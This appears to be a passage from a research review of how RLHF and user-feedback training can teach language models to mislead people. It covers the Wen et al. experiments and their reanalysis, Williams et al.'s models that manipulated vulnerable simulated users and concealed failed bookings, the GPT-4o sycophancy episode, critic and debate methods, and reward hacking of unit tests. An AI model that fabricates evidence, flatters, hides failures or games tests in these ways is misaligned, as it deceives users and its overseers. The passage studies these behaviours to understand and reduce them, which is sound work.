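Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people could not have produced this result. The statistical evidence is weaker for the ten programmers (p = 0.049) than for the readers (p = 0.003). People did not try less hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540). When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. They took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their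 training code worked.

The evaluators' comments show how the outputs misled them. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, it supported one argument about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason to agree. The original model sometimes argued for answer A and finished by defending B, which showed evaluators that the argument was unreliable, while the trained model stuck to one answer.

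Wrong programs written after RLHF often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on those tests. In one case, evaluators recognized that the earlier model's program was wrong but accepted the trained model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

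### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the questions with the general reward, they reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy. They then found that their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

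The cause was the text that the models received in training. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The two reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story, so they could not check whether the argument was true. The policy had to guess the answer, and training could reliably reward only better arguments.

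Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setup with three main changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues ran a further test to separate these changes. With the new model but the old cuts to the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so even the modest decline in the original result depended on the older model or on the lack of reasoning before the answer, though they did not establish which.

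The original team replied that it had left the information out deliberately, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article and the judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. It also argued that companies without a leading laboratory's computing budget often have to shorten text. The point about time is persuasive, because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the policy, since a company that wants questions answered about a document will normally let the model read it. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier research had other aids that the reward model lacked, and the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story.

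The reanalysis is also limited because it reran only one of the three setups, with enough computing power for one run at a time, and included no human evaluators. Nobody has measured how often a model that answers 72% of questions correctly would convince people with its arguments for the 28% it gets wrong.

The programming result is weakened but not overturned. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task. Its reward, passing two easy tests, was also flawed, but Wen and colleagues described the flaw openly and modelled it on what evaluators do.

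The human measurements still support the conclusion that RLHF can teach a model to write arguments that mislead both people and reward models when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the policy often can't find the right answer. The question-answering experiment does not support the stronger claim that standard practice has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how much this incentive affects models trained in the ordinary way on paid raters' comparisons.

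### Training on users' approval

A paid rater usually reveals nothing about themselves to the model, so a trick has to work on raters in general, but a user's messages can reveal their mood, opinions and weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when its users also supply the reward.

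The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, and received ratings from them. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with a method called KTO, which learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer rather than a comparison of two answers. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

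| Situation | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards support | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Is unsure, and gives better ratings later after taking the action | To leave out the harms |
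| Political questions | Reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking case is an everyday example of the hidden error message described by Lang and colleagues. Users who heard about the failure tended to give bad ratings, so the model stopped mentioning it. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the training method had no special way to search for it and could only reinforce outputs the model happened to produce. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

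In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a small minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2%, the model learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else properly, because only a policy that tells the two groups apart gets high ratings from both. The background descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

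This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a 2% minority scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety training data into each round, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter caught false claims of success but missed gentler steering, so the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and learned to steer users with questions, such as whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

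The simulated users are the study's weak point. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harm, and they call the setup for risky actions unrealistic because the harmful choice always turns out well for the user. They argue that a small minority of real people with exploitable habits would be enough to cause the problem, and they cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way. The reanalysis, which Carroll also co-wrote, weakens that evidence. Real products provide some evidence too, including the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

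### Does deception need intent?

Lang and colleagues adopt a definition in which deception means systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. A policy can meet this definition without intending to deceive, because in their model the pursuit is only training pushing the policy towards higher apparent performance. Other researchers they cite define deception as requiring intention.

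Leaving intention out of the definition has clear advantages. The raters of the robot hand were just as wrong whether or not anything meant to fool them, and a researcher can measure an overestimate without settling what goes on inside a network. The disadvantage is that a policy counts as deceptively inflating its performance only relative to some other policy, so the label may apply to the same behaviour under one reference policy and not under another.

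Whether a model intends to mislead would matter for predicting what it does next. A policy that has only picked up one misleading habit should stop misleading people once developers train the habit away, whereas one that aims for approval might find a new trick for each one it loses. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant moved from false claims to discouragement when the filter blocked the claims. This looks like aiming for approval, but ordinary reinforcement explains the shift just as well, because the researchers retrained the assistant on the filtered conversations, and the filter had changed which replies earned a reward.

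Williams and colleagues also looked for intent in the model's written reasoning. They let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying to the same user, described as vulnerable in one version and independent in the other. With the vulnerable version, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive, and almost always justified this as being for the user's own good. In rare cases it gave openly harmful motives. Training had never used a scratchpad, so these justifications had generalized to a new format. The researchers call this motivated reasoning but do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

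The comparison between the two versions of the user is better evidence of intention than the reasoning is. It shows that the harmful replies depend on signs that the person is easy to influence, which is the kind of dependence a test of intention would check for. But if only vulnerable users rewarded encouragement during training, a system with no aims would show the same pattern.

A model may also make claims without regard to whether they are true, which is different from both lying and honest error. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its term for this from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The researchers studied a shopping assistant that had to say whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted. The assistant's information sometimes confirmed the feature, sometimes ruled it out, and sometimes didn't mention it. They compared a small Llama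 3 model before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information said about the feature | Claimed that the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They compared these beliefs with what it told customers. A model is sincere if its claims rise and fall with its beliefs, lying systematically if they move in opposite directions, and indifferent to the truth if the two are unrelated. Their index of indifference is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim, so it is 0 for both a perfectly honest model and a perfectly consistent liar.

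After RLHF, the model's claims followed its information much less closely. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The researchers conclude that the model could mostly still identify the answer but had become less committed to reporting it. The claims still depended partly on the facts, since the model claimed an absent feature less often than a present one. These measurements may be imperfect because another language model classified the claims, and because answers to multiple-choice questions may not capture the information the model uses when it talks to a customer.

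These distinctions matter for detecting deception. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, this kind of probe ranked a bad output above a good one 99.3% of the time. On Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. They had improved the probe's design, so a crude method probably doesn't fully explain the failure. A model with a built-in trigger may carry a distinct internal signal when it misbehaves, while one that has merely learned which programs pass easy tests may carry none. Similarly, in most of the question-answering examples, the policy had never seen the part of the story that held the answer, so it had no hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

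## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the checks that passed it

Williams and colleagues had to simulate the users whose approval trained their models. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on approval from real users. Within four days of releasing the update, it began withdrawing it because the chatbot had become too eager to please. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second describes the checks that the update passed before release.

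### Four days in April

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout of an updated version started on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, early usage and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

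The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

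The investigation gives reason to doubt that the rollback solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". These included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so the April update can't be the whole explanation.

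### Users' clicks as a reward signal

OpenAI trains its updates on a weighted mix of reward signals. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Williams and colleagues point out that this data costs nothing to collect, could allow continuous training, and serves a company's interest in satisfied customers. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer was good. Paid raters follow instructions and usually judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers about their own essays, plans and quarrels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expected the bias towards agreement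 to be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users do here.

The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that the combination caused the sycophancy. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

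Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, and each of three changes gives flattery an extra 0.12 points. The starting policy flatters 30% of the time, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

| Changes included | Reward gap in favour of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
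|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 2% |
| Any one | −0.18 | 7% |
| Any two | −0.06 | 19% |
| All three | +0.06 | 44% |

Each change on its own leaves flattery far below its starting rate. When the changes are combined, the rate climbs quickly because their extra points add up and training amplifies the total.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company does not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would show how much the clicks contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But if the March version was already sycophantic, a signal added in April can't have been the only cause.

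OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, while the second calls the April signal "additional". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time. Both accounts could be true if earlier training used the feedback differently or gave it less weight.

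### What each check found

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the update before releasing it. The last was an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
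| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to go on to the A/B test |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged the behavior and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

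OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The accounts may differ partly because of labels, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. Either way, OpenAI knew before the launch that some of its testers were uneasy.

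OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and the favourable results of automated evaluations and A/B tests, and it has since said that releasing the update was the wrong call. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the testers. The strength of the testers' warning is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

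### Why approval could not reveal the fault

The A/B test had little chance of catching the problem because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, which training had already rewarded. If users tend to prefer flattery, that preference raises both the reward and the test result. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against judging a model with the same people whose feedback had trained it. The reduction's fifth assumption, that those giving feedback want what the designers want, fails here if users give higher ratings to behaviour that the Model Spec discourages.

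Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. The preprint reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In the two vignette experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is in the wrong. They took the place of the person the forum had blamed, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or sided with the forum. One experiment also varied how human and warm the reply sounded, and the other told participants that the reply came from either a person or an AI. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict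 of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Vignettes, varied style | Vignettes, varied source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
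| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The first two rows resemble the measures OpenAI used in its A/B test. A developer comparing the two live chatbots on those rows alone would have released the sycophantic one, and a larger test would only have made the developer more confident in that choice. The harm appears only in the last two rows, which thumbs ratings and usage figures don't capture.

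Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but the reply affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. Many also described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The experiments had no neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval, so the results can't separate a liking for validation from a dislike of criticism. Either would raise the agreeable model's ratings. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the validation may have been deserved. All participants lived in the United States, and they reported whether they intended to return, not whether they did. OpenAI's own test offers some evidence about actual returns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the April version were more likely to come back daily.

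However, many people complained about the update as soon as it was released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. The users in the A/B test may also have enjoyed individual answers without wanting a chatbot that praised everything. OpenAI similarly says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If so, clicks can be a poor guide to what users want. The update may have been caught quickly because its flattery was so obvious. The descriptions from Cheng and colleagues' participants suggest that subtler validation could go unnoticed.

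### What changed in later releases

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its honesty, accuracy and personality, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

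The first major release after that was GPT-5, in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two changes. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It also measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, so users' approval was no longer the only evidence from real use.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model | GPT-5 thinking model |
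|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on a fixed test set (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Change in sycophancy in early A/B tests, free users | Baseline | −69% | Not reported |
| Change in sycophancy in early A/B tests, paid users | Baseline | −75% | Not reported |

These improvements are large, but they depend on how well the scorer detects sycophancy, as does the penalty for agreement that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proposed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same scorer produced the training rewards and the test results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, welcomed the change but wrote that the sycophancy "still isn't great".

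OpenAI then turned to users in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Commercial pressure was still strong that month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

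By April 2026, OpenAI was also testing new models on recent real conversations, as its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains. The company took anonymised conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new answers would break its policies or deceive users. This method can find faults that users don't notice, but only those the labels cover, and OpenAI warns that its estimates can be significantly biased.

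There is less evidence about other developers' release checks. Anthropic had a sycophancy evaluation as early as 2022, but having a test did not guarantee that a model would be free of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek on 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model validated users far more often than people did.

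In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements even when A/B tests looked good. The August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models tested that commitment. The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it reports one such measurement, of how the models behaved in long conversations with simulated users in distress. On self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would monitor it and investigate the discrepancy. The online evidence was better than in April 2025 because it counted undesirable responses and not just users' approval, and OpenAI published the unfavourable result with the release.

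## Repairs to human feedback and the new weaknesses they brought

After April 2025, OpenAI mostly changed the checks that a finished model has to pass. Other researchers have tried to repair the judgements that models learn from. Ensembles and the KL penalty limit how far training can exploit those judgements but don't change them, and a penalty for agreement corrects one known bias. The repairs below change who or what does the judging. Each removes or weakens at least one of the reduction's five assumptions but introduces a new one.

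| Repair | Assumption it removes or weakens | What must be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics that point out faults to raters | 2 (raters judge correctly) and part of 1 (raters can see what matters) | The critic finds the faults that matter, and raters can tell its real finds from its invented ones |
| Debate, or a critic trained against the policy | 2 and part of 4 (training does not push the policy to where the judge is wrong) | A sound argument wins more easily than a misleading one |
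| Rewards checked by machine | 2 and 3 (a reward model predicts judgements on new outputs) | Passing the test means doing the task |
| Model judges applying written principles | 2, as far as it concerns human raters | The principles cover what matters, and the judge applies them as their writers meant |

### AI critics that point out faults

Checking a fault is usually easier than finding it. A rater who would miss a bug in a long program may be able to confirm it in a minute once someone points to the line. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built on this difference. They trained language models on human-written critiques of summaries, then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in new summaries. Some raters also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

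Raters who were shown a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. That could mean they accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers had people write summaries with a hidden flaw. Assisted raters found the flaw 45% of the time, and unassisted raters 27%. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, against 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Still, assisted raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

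The raters in this experiment listed flaws, whereas RLHF needs them to compare answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with. They also found that models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to describe the flaw, in which case a critique can't help the rater find it. They saw no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models.

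OpenAI then applied the idea to code from real ChatGPT requests. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' rankings of critiques. All five assumptions now apply to the critic's training, since someone has to judge critiques correctly. To make judging easier, contractors first planted a subtle bug in a program and wrote down what it was, so when they ranked critiques of that program, they already knew one fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on the researchers' automated tests.

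CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes reviewing each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones 63% of the time, even though this set contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed.

The critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but they also made more false complaints, though fewer than the critic did.

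McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between real and imaginary bugs. Their system drafts many critiques and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it comments on. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and comments on three passages, while another scores 0.7 and comments on six. With a bonus of 0.05, the first has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.00. With a bonus of 0.15, the second does, 1.60 to 1.45, and it probably contains both more real bugs and more imaginary ones. They could not determine the best bonus because that would have meant running a full round of RLHF at each setting, which was too expensive.

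The study did not measure whether the critic leads to a better policy, and it gives a reason why it might not. A critic that directs every rater to the same nonexistent fault would replace their scattered mistakes with a systematic error.

The critic did find many faults that raters had missed. It examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem lowered the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second rater lowered the rating of such answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the critic chose which answers got a second look, and a persuasive critique can lower a rating without being right.

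### When raters trust the help too much

How much raters gain depends on what they are shown. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. A model with a search engine also judged each sentence 50 times, with the majority verdict serving as its answer and the size of the majority as its confidence.

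The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed raters different parts of the model's work. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Raters who saw only search results and quoted passages did better when the model was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. With only this evidence, the combined accuracy of people and model reached 91.3%.

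The benefit did not last. By a later round the raters had practised, and their unassisted accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Evidently, some of the assistant's contribution was skill that raters could learn on their own.

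Access to evidence isn't a safeguard in itself, either. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and they could check its answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which people talking to a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who talked to it for longer were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people answering what they knew and deferring on the rest, a method that helps less as models come to know more than their users.

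### Debate and critics trained to win

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to counter this deference. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, a person or weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards each side for exposing the other's mistakes. This helps the judge find flaws, but the method works only if sound arguments are more persuasive than misleading ones.

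In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical topics, in debates and other formats. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, which was not a significant change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast on claims about COVID-19: debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

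These gains are real, but 57.6% on a choice between two statements isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer. In the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw opposing cases did no better than raters without help, and may have ignored the cases.

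Results with model judges are more mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation based on five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it.

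The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and had no effect in two. In the three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge took the critic's word and did less checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is more useful for training because approving a bad answer teaches the policy to repeat it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

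Adding judges is a cheaper idea but, as with ensembles of reward models, it helps only if they make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges, but no panel of models improved significantly. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the reason in a formula. If each of K judges errs at rate ε, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their pooled error is

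ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (K − 1) × ρ) / K

Averaging the scores of three uncorrelated judges reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's, but with a correlation of 0.9 it falls only to 93%. In *SLMJury*'s tests, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

None of the debaters in these tests learned from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on such verdicts, using mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human raters.) A smaller Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, much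 as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Weaker model as judge | 72.6% |
| The same judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
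| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Policies exploited the same bias in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which stopped the exploitation but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors at length. They think a critic trained this way will exploit its judge unless the developers limit it.

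The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for opposing them, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic came to rely on bluffs that the judge often believed. Letting the first player reply to the critic repaired much of the damage. Debate therefore reduced the total difficulty on this task, because the same weak judge supported a better policy for longer. The remaining difficulty moved into designing the rules of the debate, and the researchers found workable rules with the help of an answer key, which many tasks don't have.

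When the judge chose between two solutions, which is closer to the comparisons of ordinary RLHF, the policy exploited it faster than when the judge scored a single solution.

### Rewards checked by machine

Where an answer key exists, developers can train on it directly. This practice spread from late 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A program compares the model's final answer with the key, or runs its code on chosen inputs and checks the results (unit tests). Flattery doesn't affect the program, and no reward model has to predict a rater's preferences, so assumptions 2 and 3 no longer apply. Elasky and colleagues note that models lag in fields where a program can't easily mark the work, such as creative writing and the design of experiments.

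However, a test is a written reward function, and like the points in CoastRunners, it can reward something other than the goal. A policy is most likely to learn to exploit this on hard tasks, where few honest answers pass. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers pass a test by exploiting a gap in it. All passing answers earn the same reward, so training makes failing answers rare but leaves the ratio of honest to exploiting answers among those that pass unchanged.

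| Starting answers that pass honestly | Share of passing answers that exploit the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If gaps are equally easy to find at every level of difficulty, as assumed in the calculation, the trained policy's successes are least trustworthy on the problems it could barely solve before, where a developer most wants to see progress.

Answer keys have a weakness too, because they check only the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a problem meant to test mathematical analysis, which a model solves by bisection, a numerical search that repeatedly halves an interval. Every step is correct, but the solution doesn't show the skill being tested. When three models audited the same 300 solutions for such shortcuts, the Google and Anthropic models flagged about 26% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Answer keys removed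 the rater from the reward, but auditing for shortcuts brings back a judge, and these judges disagree as human raters did.

Kenton and colleagues also found that a policy rewarded using the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when a model judge supplied the reward. They don't know why, but training on exact answers may lead a policy to learn things that help only with problems it has already seen.

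Exploiting tests, usually called reward hacking, may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's production training and reported in November 2025 that it can lead to emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to situations unrelated to the tests.

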